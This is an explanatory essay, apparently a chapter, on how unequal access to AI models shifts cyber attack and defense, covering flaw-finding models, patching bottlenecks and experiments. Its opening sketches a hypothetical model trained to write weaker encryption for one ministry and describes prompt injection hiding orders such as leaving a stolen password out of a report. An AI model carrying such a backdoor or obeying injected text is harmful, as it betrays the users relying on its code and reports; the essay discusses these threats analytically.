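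Suppose a developer trained a model to write slightly weaker encryption code whenever a file mentioned a particular ministry. Even if the ministry ran the model on its own servers, with no connection to the developer, the model could still put the weakness into the ministry's code. Ordinary tests would miss it unless they happened to use the ministry's name. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 reports nothing like this hypothetical case, but the tests it describes cover ability, refusals and resistance to outside manipulation, not behavior planted in training. The US government takes the possibility seriously. CAISI's duties include assessing security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems, according to NIST, its parent agency.

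Outside manipulation is a more ordinary danger, especially for an incident responder who gives a model text that an attacker wrote. The attacker could hide instructions in that text, such as an order to leave a stolen password out of the report. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind in simulated office tasks, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to compromise than other open models but less time than the closed American ones.

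Users of closed models cannot verify the training either, and they have less to examine. Outside researchers can study an open model's weights, and a user's copy stays the same after testing, whereas a provider can change a hosted model overnight. Help from an open-weight model is therefore no less verifiable than help from a closed one. The two differ in whom the user has to trust and in whether anyone can be held responsible if that trust is misplaced.

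An organization can reduce its need to trust a model by limiting what the model can do. For example, it could let the model read logs on an isolated machine and have a person check its conclusions against the original records. Hugging Face's use was fairly close to this, since the job was to analyze a record of past events. The risk is greater when a model runs commands on live systems or writes code that goes straight into use.

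### Dependence on Chinese developers

Saxe worries about that kind of use. In his thought experiment, models under China's indirect control do 80% of the AI work in liberal democracies and run commands on those countries' servers, which he compares to China controlling Windows.

Chinese models appeal to governments that lack access to restricted American ones. DeepSeek released its V4 models with open weights at about a seventh of the price of Claude Opus 4.7, and ORF Middle East calls them part of a Chinese "counter-offer" during the dispute over Mythos. American open models have been weaker. On Epoch's general index, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scores 140.8, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6. Ondrejka wants Washington to treat American open models as a defense asset, partly because classified networks cannot connect to a commercial service. Such models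 would also give other countries a second source of weights that nobody could switch off.

A ministry that switches from a hosted American model to a downloaded Chinese one depends on Chinese developers instead, but a cutoff would harm it more slowly. A suspension like the one in June can stop a ministry's work the same evening. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the ministry's system would keep running but fall further behind the best models. A model that was six or seven months behind would be 18 or 19 months behind a year later. That would be tolerable for summarizing documents but dangerous for defending a tax portal, though the ministry would have time to look for a replacement.

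Developers still decide whether and when to release a model's weights. In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company chose this delay itself, but Beijing could order a longer one or stop a release altogether. Washington could likewise restrict American releases or forbid its contractors to use Chinese models. Neither government could recall the copies people already have. Saxe doubts that restrictions would hold, because they would require more cooperation than the two countries have managed on Taiwan, Iran or climate change.

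Delaying an open-weight release by two weeks does a laggard very little harm. A long delay would deprive it of the strongest model it can get without anyone's permission, while the leaders kept their closed models. It would also keep that model from the criminals who attack the laggard, so the laggard might still be better off, but only if someone used the extra months to fix the software it runs.

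## How does unequal access shift the balance between attack and defense?

When attackers and defenders both get better AI, which side gains more depends on how many of a program's flaws they find. Better tools mostly help attackers when each side finds only a few flaws, and help defenders more when both sides find nearly all of them. If only one side has the better tools, the outcome can be far more lopsided. How far the damage spreads depends on whether one organization's defenses also protect others.

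### Why equal growth can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A on average and the defender finds D. Each side finds a random selection, and the defender patches the flaws it finds, so the attacker can't use them. On average, the attacker is left with A × (N − D) ÷ N flaws that the defender doesn't know about, known as zero days.

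Suppose a program has ten flaws. If the attacker and defender each find one, the attacker has an average of 0.9 zero days (flaws it knows about and the defender doesn't). If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. It falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and to zero if both find all ten. Early on, the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero days. Later, more searching leaves the attacker with fewer, because the defender has found most of the flaws.

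The same pattern appears in how much work each side has to do. If the defender finds five of the ten flaws, the attacker needs to find only two to expect one zero day, so the defender has to do two and a half times as much work as the attacker. If the defender finds only one flaw, or finds nine, the attacker has to do slightly more work than the defender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe get a similar result for ground invasions. A small army leaves gaps in its line where an invader can concentrate its forces, but a large enough army can fill the whole front. The pattern arises under four conditions: a fully defended point is safe, the defender can eventually defend every point, it leaves gaps until then, and a breakthrough at any one point does real harm.

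Missile defense probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, 4% of the missiles get through. That is an average of 0.4 missiles out of 10, but 4 out of 100. The ship is therefore worse off when ten times as many missiles and interceptors are fired, and it probably cannot fire many more interceptors at once without their getting in one another's way.

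Some AI-assisted attacks, such as fraud, may resemble missiles more than software flaws, because a fraudster can always write another email, while a program has a limited number of flaws at any one time. A filter that stops 99.9% of fraudulent messages lets through about one if a fraudster sends a thousand, and about a thousand if they send a million. The paper leaves this kind of attack for future work, so its optimistic long-run conclusion about software flaws may not apply to fraud.

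### What happens when only one side has the better tool?

A simpler model, which is an illustration and not Garfinkel and Dafoe's own, shows the effect of unequal access. Let *a* be the chance that the attacker finds any given flaw, and *d* the chance that the defender finds and fixes it first. The attacker can use a flaw if it finds it and the defender does not, which has probability *a*(1 − *d*). The chance that a given flaw is unusable is therefore 1 − *a*(1 − *d*). If the flaws are independent, the chance that all N are unusable is that number multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

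1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))^N.

The table applies this to a program with 20 flaws.

| Situation | Attacker finds | Defender finds and fixes | Usable flaws on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 10% | 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| Both middling | 50% | 50% | 5.0 | 99.7% |
| Both very strong | 99% | 99% | 0.2 | 18% |
| Attacker far ahead | 90% | 10% | 16.2 | Nearly 100% |
| Defender far ahead | 50% | 99% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

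Equal access does not make the defender safer until both sides are very good at finding flaws. If each side finds 90% of the flaws, the attacker's chance of success is 85%, the same as when each found 10%.

The defender's ability matters more here than the attacker's. A defender who fixes 99% of the flaws has only an 18% risk of exposure, even to an attacker who finds every flaw. A defender who fixes 10% is almost certain to be exposed to a strong attacker and has an 85% chance of being exposed to a weak one. Keeping the best models away from criminals therefore does little for such a defender if the criminals need only one usable flaw, but it helps more if they want many, because the average number of usable flaws falls from 16.2 to 1.8.

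### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is the time between finding a flaw and installing the patch. Suppose the defender finds 99% of the flaws but installs only 80% of the patches before the attack. It then fixes about 79% of the flaws in time, and the risk from an attacker who finds half of all the flaws rises from 9.5% to 89%. A government could give a hospital the world's best bug finder and see little benefit if the hospital can restart its systems only twice a year.

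The model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, which is doubtful if they use the same AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than human experts do, and they show that overlap favors the defender. In the extreme case, everyone finds flaws in the same order, starting with the easiest. If both sides find half of the 20 flaws, they find the same ten and the attacker can use none, compared with five on average when they search independently. This supports Saxe's argument that equal access should favor defenders. But overlap barely helps a defender who is far behind. If the attacker finds the easiest 90% and the defender the easiest 10%, the attacker still has 16 usable flaws.

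New code brings new flaws, so defenders must keep finding and fixing them. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the long run to favor defense decisively only if defenders find most flaws faster than programmers introduce them. AI may make that harder by increasing the amount of code. Larger programs are also harder to defend, because a program with 200 flaws would be exposed 86% of the time even if both sides found 99% of them.

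The model is too pessimistic in some ways because it leaves out that many flaws do little harm on their own, that an intruder may need several to reach anything valuable, and that a good security team can catch someone who has already broken in. It is too optimistic in another way, because an attacker with a stolen password may not need a flaw. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing situations, but they do not predict how often real organizations will suffer attacks.

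### How protection adds up across organizations

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in patching a system as one defender. This works for a popular web browser, because anyone who finds a flaw can report it and the developer can send every user the patch, but it doesn't work when a clinic, a bank and a ministry each run their own software, because finding flaws in the bank's software doesn't help the clinic protect its own.

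Building on work by Jack Hirshleifer, the economist Hal Varian uses the example of a city wall in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) to describe three ways individual efforts can combine. If the wall's strength depends on everyone's combined work, reliability depends on total effort. If attackers can climb over the lowest section, it depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best shot.

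In a group of ten defenders, suppose seven have a 0.95 chance of resisting an attack and three have a 0.4 chance. The table shows the group's protection under each rule, and how it changes if AI help goes to the strong or the weak defenders. For the total effort rule, protection is the average of the ten chances.

| Who improves | Best shot | Average | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.95 | 0.785 | 0.40 |
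| The seven strong defenders, to 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.813 | 0.40 |
| The three weak defenders, to 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.70 |

Under the best-shot rule, only help to the strongest defenders improves overall security, while under the weakest-link rule helping them does nothing for overall security. Under the average rule, a gain of one percentage point is worth the same wherever it occurs, so help should go where it produces the largest gain for the money. That will often mean helping weak defenders, who have more room to improve, unless they lack the staff to use the help.

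The weakest-link figure may still overstate the group's security, because it assumes that the attacker tries only the least protected defender. If the attacker can try all ten, each resists independently, and one break-in exposes everyone, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95⁷ × 0.4³, or about 4%. Even if all ten were at 0.95, it would be only 60%. A large group that shares one network therefore needs to limit how far an intruder can move between members, as well as strengthen each member.

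### Who has a reason to do the work?

Each rule also affects how hard members try. When total effort or the best shot counts, Varian finds that the member with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the others rely on it. When the weakest link counts, the member with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how safe everyone is. Adding members with different costs therefore makes a total-effort system more reliable, because a new member may have lower costs than the rest, but makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a new member may have higher costs.

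*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* found strong support in laboratory experiments for the prediction that people free ride least under weakest link and most under best shot, at least when players moved one after another. Free riding is a problem for any plan to protect everyone through a few excellent defenders. Thousands of companies may rely on a free software library while each waits for another to search it for flaws. If a developer gives those companies its best model, that does not ensure that any of them will search the library.

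When a network's security depends on its weakest link, strong members may have a selfish reason to pay for weak members' security. Suppose four members value the network's safety equally, but a unit of security costs three of them $1 and the fourth $4. Without help, the fourth will do little, and extra effort by the others is wasted. In Varian's model, the best level of effort for the group depends on the average cost, here $1.75, rather than the highest. AI help that cuts the fourth member's cost would protect all four.

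Varian also considers an attacker who chooses how hard to try. Each side compares the cost of a unit of effort with what it stands to gain, and the side with the lower ratio prevails. Suppose a unit of effort costs a defender $100 to protect something worth $1 million to it, while an attacker pays $50 per unit for a prize worth $100,000. The defender's ratio is lower (1 to 10,000, versus 1 to 2,000 for the attacker), so the attacker gives up. If AI cuts only the attacker's cost, to $5, the attacker's ratio falls to 1 to 20,000. The defender must then make its maximum effort, and the attack continues anyway. If AI also cuts the defender's cost by 90%, the attacker gives up again.

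Equal improvement by attackers and defenders does not change who prevails in Varian's model, but it can help the attacker in Garfinkel and Dafoe's. This is because Varian assumes that success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, while Garfinkel and Dafoe count the flaws that only the attacker has found. Varian's model seems better suited to criminals who choose targets for profit, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's to spies who will keep looking for flaws however much effort it takes. In both models, a tool that only attackers have is bad for defenders.

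### Which rule fits which defense?

Many defenses combine several rules, so the classification below separates steps such as writing a patch and installing it.

| Defense | Closest rule | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing a flaw in widely used software | Best shot | The most capable searcher, if it shares what it finds |
| Installing the patch on unconnected computers | Average | How many users install it |
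| Keeping intruders out of a shared network | Weakest link | The least protected member |
| Keeping a model's weights secret | Weakest link | The holder with the poorest security |
| Designing a vaccine | Best shot | The most capable laboratory, if others can make the vaccine |
| Vaccinating a population | Average | The share of people vaccinated, and where they live |
| Noticing a new outbreak early | Between average and weakest link | Surveillance in the place where it starts |

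A laboratory can warn the world of an outbreak only once it has a sample, and the outbreak may start far away from it. Detection is therefore not purely a best-shot problem, in which one alert laboratory would be enough. Suppose a disease is equally likely to emerge in any of ten regions, and cases double every week, starting from one. Seven regions detect it after one week, at two cases, and three detect it after six weeks, at 64. The average number of cases at detection is then 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 64, or 20.6, and the three slow regions account for 93% of it.

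If AI halved the delay in the seven fast regions, the average would fall only to about 20.2, compared with 3.8 if it halved the delay in the three slow regions. In practice, a traveler might carry the disease to a region with good surveillance before six weeks had passed, which would reduce the difference. But because outbreaks grow exponentially, the slowest regions matter much more than an equal number of fast ones.

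Giving more organizations access to a restricted model strengthens the least protected defenders but also gives thieves more places to try. If each organization had an independent 1% chance per year of letting a thief use the model, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 11% with 12 organizations, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. A developer can cut off a stolen account, but nobody can recall stolen weights, so this risk is a better argument for keeping the weights in a few hands than for keeping hospitals from using the model over the internet.

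### Forty-four effects and no overall winner

Simple models leave out much of what makes cyber conflict distinctive. Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), took a broader approach in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims by other scholars about what cyber conflict is like. He then considered how each might be affected by AI ranging from error-prone assistants to systems better than any human expert.

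He lists 44 likely effects and concludes that no single answer covers them all. For example, attackers choose whom to strike and when, and one success may be enough for them. Defenders design and can monitor the networks where the fighting takes place, and they outnumber the attackers. He calls his assessments preliminary and does not weigh the effects against each other, so counting the entries on each side would not show which has the advantage. The list is still useful for checking whether a simple model has missed something.

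Lohn treats access as a separate question from how capable AI becomes. A few organizations might control the best systems, they might sell them widely without being able to police their use, or the systems might spread beyond anyone's control. Controlled access could give some defenders stronger tools than others. He also notes that this difference matters less when a task is so simple that a better model adds nothing. For example, a town council does not need the best model to turn on two-factor login for its staff.

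In a policy brief from the same project, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn argues that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers, provided that AI does defensive work reliably and defenders keep up with the discovery of new flaws. Reliability matters because a bad patch can do as much damage as the attack it was meant to stop, whereas attackers can usually tolerate mistakes. He is also concerned that even if both sides get the same capability, practical or organizational obstacles might keep defenders from using it.

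His remedies for these problems include funding software that mathematicians can prove secure and "live patching", which changes a program without restarting it. In the flaw model, provable security reduces the number of flaws, and live patching increases the share that the defender fixes in time. If a program had 5 flaws instead of 20, the risk when both sides find 99% of them would fall from 18% to 5%. But if the defender fixed only 10% and the attacker found 90%, the risk would still be above 99%. Lagging defenders would therefore still need to catch up, unless better-designed software eliminated nearly all of the flaws.

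Lohn has since become more worried about layered defenses. His May 2025 brief calls them promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December, according to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), he was warning that adaptive, large-scale attacks could break them. Scale alone could weaken them. If an intruder has a 10% chance of passing each of three layers, one attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, but a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Defenders who notice the first few failures can block the intruder.

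Analysts disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, suggests that new developments in AI may help attackers disproportionately. It lists the growing cost of running the most capable models as one challenge. That cost is probably a greater burden for a defender who has to search all of its systems than for an attacker who can pick one.

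An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that AI automation will make the least difference where state-backed attackers face large, wealthy organizations. These organizations have more data about their own networks, and AI tends to work better with more data. If that is right, a big bank would benefit more than a small clinic from the same defensive AI system. But the article also notes that as attacks get harder, some states may gamble on a single dramatic strike, which raises the risk of accidental escalation.

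### An experiment with the same AI on both sides

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested AI attackers against AI defenders in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a hacking practice platform. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux computers and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other's. Each team had one AI agent for attack and another for defense, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. The defending agent had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent got only the other machine's network address.

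With two teams per match, there were 46 attempts at each task.

| Result | Successes out of 46 | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% | 17–43% |
| Defender patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40–68% |
| Defender also keeps all services running | 11 | 23.9% | 14–38% |
| Defender also keeps the attacker out throughout | 7 | 15.2% | 8–28% |

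Defense looked almost twice as successful as attack until the researchers required services to keep running. The defending agents often broke something that worked by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. This is the reliability problem that Lohn describes. A hospital would not consider a flaw successfully fixed if its AI took the patient records offline to do it.

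Under the stricter requirements, the difference between attack and defense was not statistically significant. The attackers' success rate was 4.3 percentage points higher than the defenders' rate for patching with services running, but the 95% interval runs from 13.6 points in the defenders' favor to 22.3 points in the attackers'. The experiment was too small to rule out a substantial advantage for either side.

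The tasks are also hard to compare. A defender could pass the strictest test because the attacker never found a way in, or fail it for breaking an unrelated service even after fixing the only flaw that mattered. The 15-minute limit may have hurt attackers more, since a full attack takes several steps. Only one attacking agent won complete control of a machine. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt that software.

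The experiment's main limitation for studying unequal access is that both sides had the same model, so it does not show what happens when one side is a generation ahead. It does show that equal access does not guarantee a defensive advantage when services must keep running. Researchers could test unequal access by giving a newer model to the attackers in one trial and to the defenders in another, with everything else unchanged. They could also vary how much administrative help the defenders get, since many weak organizations lack both that help and the model.

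The results are also dated, because Claude Sonnet 4 came out almost a year before Mythos Preview. Newer models may be better at patching without breaking things, which would help defenders, or at completing long attacks. Tests that measure only attack, such as AISI's simulated networks, cannot show which improvement is larger.

### When is it enough to serve the best defenders first?

Giving the best defenders access first works well when their work protects others without any action on their part, as when a browser developer's patch installs automatically on every user's computer. But these defenders have to share their fixes, and the fixes have to reach users before attackers can find the same flaws.

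The developer also has to be thorough. In the 20-flaw example, suppose the attacker finds 10% of the flaws and early access lets the defender fix 90%, up from 10%. The risk that the attacker finds at least one unfixed flaw falls from 85% to 18%. If the attacker later gets a model that finds 90%, the risk returns to 85%. The head start has a lasting benefit only if the defender uses it to fix nearly every flaw or to make the software harder to attack in some other way.

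When protection depends on the average security of all defenders, helping the strongest first is a reasonable start, but the benefits soon diminish. These defenders were already fairly safe, so further help prevents fewer attacks than it would elsewhere. A developer could extend access to progressively weaker defenders until it reaches organizations that can't use the model well, and then pay for people or services to help them instead.

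Strong defenses for some members of a group are not enough when a weak member can expose the others or when the threat may begin in a poorly defended place. Lohn notes that small organizations can be critical links in a supply chain and give attackers a way into larger targets. A defense ministry might have the best model available and still have its plans stolen from a contractor with 20 employees. The ministry would gain more from securing the contractor, or giving it fewer plans, than from further improving its own network.

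It is also not enough for software that only one organization uses, such as a national tax portal. The hardest cases are organizations with old systems and few security staff, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls "trailing-edge organizations." They may be unable to install even patches that others write for them.

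## Does access make poorly resourced defenders safer?

The organizations that most need help with cyber defense are often the least able to use it. In 2026, AI found flaws much faster than people fixed them. Access made weak organizations safer mainly where someone inside or outside the organization had time to check the results and install the patches.

### When attacks become cheap

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone argue that many "trailing-edge organizations", a term they coined, have been safe only because they weren't worth attacking. Until recently, a skilled person had to pick the target, adapt the attack and work out what was valuable once inside. Few people can do this, many of them can earn good money legally, and those who turn to crime risk arrest. Attackers therefore had time for only a small share of the organizations they could have broken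 into.

Suppose an attack on a dental clinic has a 10% chance of earning a criminal $50,000. The expected gain is $5,000, so the attack isn't worthwhile if it takes $20,000 of skilled labor. If AI cuts that cost to $1,000, the attack becomes worthwhile, with an expected profit of $4,000, even though the clinic's security hasn't changed.

An attack breaks even when its chance of success equals its cost divided by the prize. At a cost of $20,000, that chance is 40%, well above the criminal's actual chance of breaking into the clinic. At $1,000 it is 2%, and the clinic would have to become five times harder to break into before the same criminal lost interest. Real criminals also consider the risk of prison, but Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken that deterrent. Investigators often identify attackers by their habits, such as reused code or regular working hours, and an attack run by AI leaves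 fewer of these clues.

Some evidence suggests that this has begun. Google's security researchers found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a newly released patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). But most known flaws still go unused. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued by mid-November, only about 200 were on the US government's list of those attackers are known to have exploited. The list depends on somebody noticing the attack, and a clinic without security staff may never notice one.

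Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor login, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The 32% figure probably somewhat understates how many businesses install updates promptly, because a shop whose laptops update automatically may be up to date without a policy.

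Large companies can also lag behind on security. In March 2017, Equifax, an American credit reporting company, received a warning about Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications. Staff began patching within days but overlooked one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before anyone noticed in late July. Years earlier, an audit had recommended that Equifax keep an accurate inventory of its systems, but the company had not acted on it. Murphy and Stone think an AI system that kept such an inventory could have found the overlooked application.

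Underspending on security can make sense for an organization even when it is bad for everyone else. Suppose a clinic faces a 10% chance each year of a break-in that would cost it $200,000 and its patients $400,000. Preventing the break-in would cost $30,000 a year, which is more than the clinic's expected loss of $20,000 but only half the total expected loss of $60,000. Murphy and Stone therefore want governments to subsidize security audits for small organizations and to let people sue companies that lose their data through negligence. They concede that lawsuits would put less pressure on small organizations, which may not know the rules.

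Many organizations start spending on security only after an attack. If thousands of them suffer attacks at about the same time, they will compete for the same few specialists, and modernizing their systems could take years.

### From discovery to installation

When someone reports a flaw in a free software library that a hospital's appointment system uses, someone first has to triage the report, which means confirming that the flaw is real, judging how serious it is and checking whether anyone had already reported it. The library's maintainer then writes and tests a patch. The company that sells the appointment system adds the patched library to its product and tests the result. Finally, the hospital tests the new version and installs it, probably at night.

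AI speeds up the first step, finding the flaw, the most. It can also help reproduce the flaw, draft the patch, run tests and list the computers that need the update. But each organization still has to decide whether to trust the result, because a bad patch can do a lot of damage. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. A hospital, for example, also has to find an hour when its doctors can manage without the system, and AI can't do that for it.

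Attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch, so defenders need to install the patch before an attack is ready. Suppose attackers need 30 days to build an attack from a patch. A hospital that installs patches after 14 days is safe from it, and one that takes 60 days is exposed for 30. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the first hospital is exposed for 13 days and the second for 59. Even the two-week patching policy that most British businesses lacked would then be too slow.

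In 2025, Murphy and Stone did not think the speed of producing patches was holding back security. They noted that software makers had met the deadline set by Google's Project Zero team, normally 90 days, for 96.9% of the flaws it reported. In 2026, because of AI, volunteer maintainers received far more reports than they could handle at that speed.

### How many flaws did anyone fix?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity about six weeks after the project's launch. Anthropic did not say how many had been fixed in total, though it reported some individual results, such as 271 flaws that Mozilla found and fixed in one version of Firefox. The company withheld details to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable, but a total count of fixes would not have told attackers where to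 look. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

Much better figures exist for a separate project, in which Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. The table compares the May counts, from Anthropic's update and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), with the November counts on the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

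| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and they patched about three a day. The share of reports that led to a patch doubled, but the number of open reports tripled. Some of the open reports need no patch because they are mistaken, duplicate another report or concern code that attackers can't reach. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

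Another 32,879 possible flaws had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic says human review limits the pace. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the possible flaws and judged 94% to be real, though that figure includes duplicates and flaws maintainers are unlikely to fix.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security company, judges the results much more harshly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, or 0.6% of the 37,966 possible flaws. It is unclear why the ledger and the dashboard disagree, but most of the difference between 0.6% and 12% comes from their different denominators. Maintainers cannot patch a flaw that nobody has told them about, so the 12% is a fairer measure of how they are coping. The 0.6% is more useful for showing how far discovery has outpaced the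 steps that follow it.

Garrity also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities he attributes to Anthropic. He takes this as evidence that the danger was overstated, but the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws in time. VulnCheck sells help with deciding which vulnerabilities matter, so it has an interest in showing that raw counts are misleading.

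*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% high or critical. A volunteer who relied on Claude's ratings would have trouble choosing what to fix first.

### What a report costs the person who receives it

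A bug finder's value to a maintainer depends heavily on how much someone checks its reports before sending them. In October, Anthropic launched a service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers ask for it and leaves much of the checking to them. The maintainers of cURL, the data transfer tool, published 34 of the service's reports. They had assessed 25 of them, confirming six (24%) as minor vulnerabilities and rejecting the other 19 as not being vulnerabilities.

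By contrast, when two European Union cyber bodies, ENISA and CERT-EU, reviewed 27 projects, 95% of the 88 issues assessed were genuine, or about three per project. OpenAI, which supplied some of the models, credits the combination of AI and human expertise. Its account omits the total number of possible flaws the models raised and the number fixed. ENISA separately found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes.

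If checking a report takes two hours, a maintainer spends about 2.1 hours checking for each genuine flaw when 95% of reports are right, and 8.3 hours when 24% are. Writing the patch takes additional time. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Sending an overworked volunteer more unchecked reports could make the software less safe, because the volunteer may take longer to reach the one that describes a serious flaw.

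Organizations with paid programmers are better able to patch vulnerabilities than projects that rely on volunteers. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its code-scanning product for businesses, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws Anthropic reported in about a year. Anthropic says this is because businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process. That explanation is plausible, though the two sets of flaws may also differ in difficulty.

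### Six flaws in a router

The Polish response team, CERT Polska, found six flaws in MikroTik's router software with GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication*. An attacker could combine two of them to take full control of a router without a password if its remote login service was open to the internet.

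eSecurity Planet's *MikroTik RouterOS Vulnerabilities Actively Exploited via SSH* (2026) dates the first known attacks on MikroTik routers to September 2 at the latest, a day before MikroTik released a patch. In *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited* (2026), CERT Polska urged owners to update immediately. NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cyber agency, told organizations to give the update the highest priority but to test it thoroughly first. That advice is harder to follow for a school with one part-time technician than for a telephone company.

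ThaiCERT's *Attacks Detected Exploiting MikroTik Router Vulnerabilities to Gain Unauthenticated System Control* (2026) explains that MikroTik's standard firewall settings block outside access to the login service, so home users who had kept those settings were safe even without the patch. One agency's access to a restricted model helped router owners in Ireland and Thailand who had no such access. But people who had changed the settings still had to hear the warning, install the update and check whether someone had already broken in. The number who did so is unknown.

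### More patches than people can test

AI has also increased the work of those who install patches. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. The November fixes brought the year's total to over 5,100. One update can contain hundreds of fixes, so the number of installations has grown much less than the number of fixes, but an update that changes more code can break something in more ways.

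Other software makers are changing how they release patches. The team behind OpenSSH, a widely used tool for remote login, plans more frequent releases because different researchers keep independently finding the same flaws. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished testing them. Both changes help organizations that can test updates themselves, but they do little for a town council that is afraid to install updates it can't test.

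Small organizations can reduce their patching work by focusing on the flaws that attackers already use. By October, only 26 of the more than 4,000 Microsoft vulnerabilities fixed in 2026 had appeared on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, according to Hackaday. Small organizations can also prioritize internet-facing software, whose flaws remain the most damaging way into EU institutions, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery*. But a flaw joins the exploited list only after someone has been attacked through it. In November, US federal agencies had three days to patch an OpenSSH flaw after it joined the list. A utility whose only IT employee was on holiday could easily miss such a deadline.

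### Triage, translation and distribution

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, argue that restricting the strongest models gives defenders a head start but doesn't ensure that they use it. They want the US government to organize a defensive effort modeled on Operation Warp Speed, its program to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. They divide the work into three parts.

The first is triage, or choosing whom to help first. One approach is to start with companies that already serve many customers, such as cloud providers. Another is to start where an attack would do the most harm, for example in electricity, water or transport. Ee and Kraprayoon would also consider recovery time, since part of a power grid may be working again within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

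Translation means turning a model into a tool that a particular kind of organization can use. A water utility can't test an AI system on the pumps that supply a city. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that national laboratories build digital twins, which are software copies of such equipment, so developers can test defensive tools on them. Utility staff would then try the tools, report problems, and keep control of critical decisions until the tools proved reliable.

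For the third part, distribution, Ee and Kraprayoon propose sending engineers to work inside hospitals and utilities, perhaps through a national service program, because these organizations can't pay engineers as much as banks do. They also doubt that the market will solve the problem soon, since security companies have little reason to build products for a small and varied group of customers.

Their proposal would require engineers as well as model credits, and the supply of engineers is its weakest point. Training them takes years, while the head start may last only months, so it makes sense to begin with tools that many organizations can use with few changes. A product that lists every device on a hospital's network could be useful in hundreds of hospitals, whereas an engineer who spends three months repairing one hospital's custom software helps only that hospital.

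### What has been funded?

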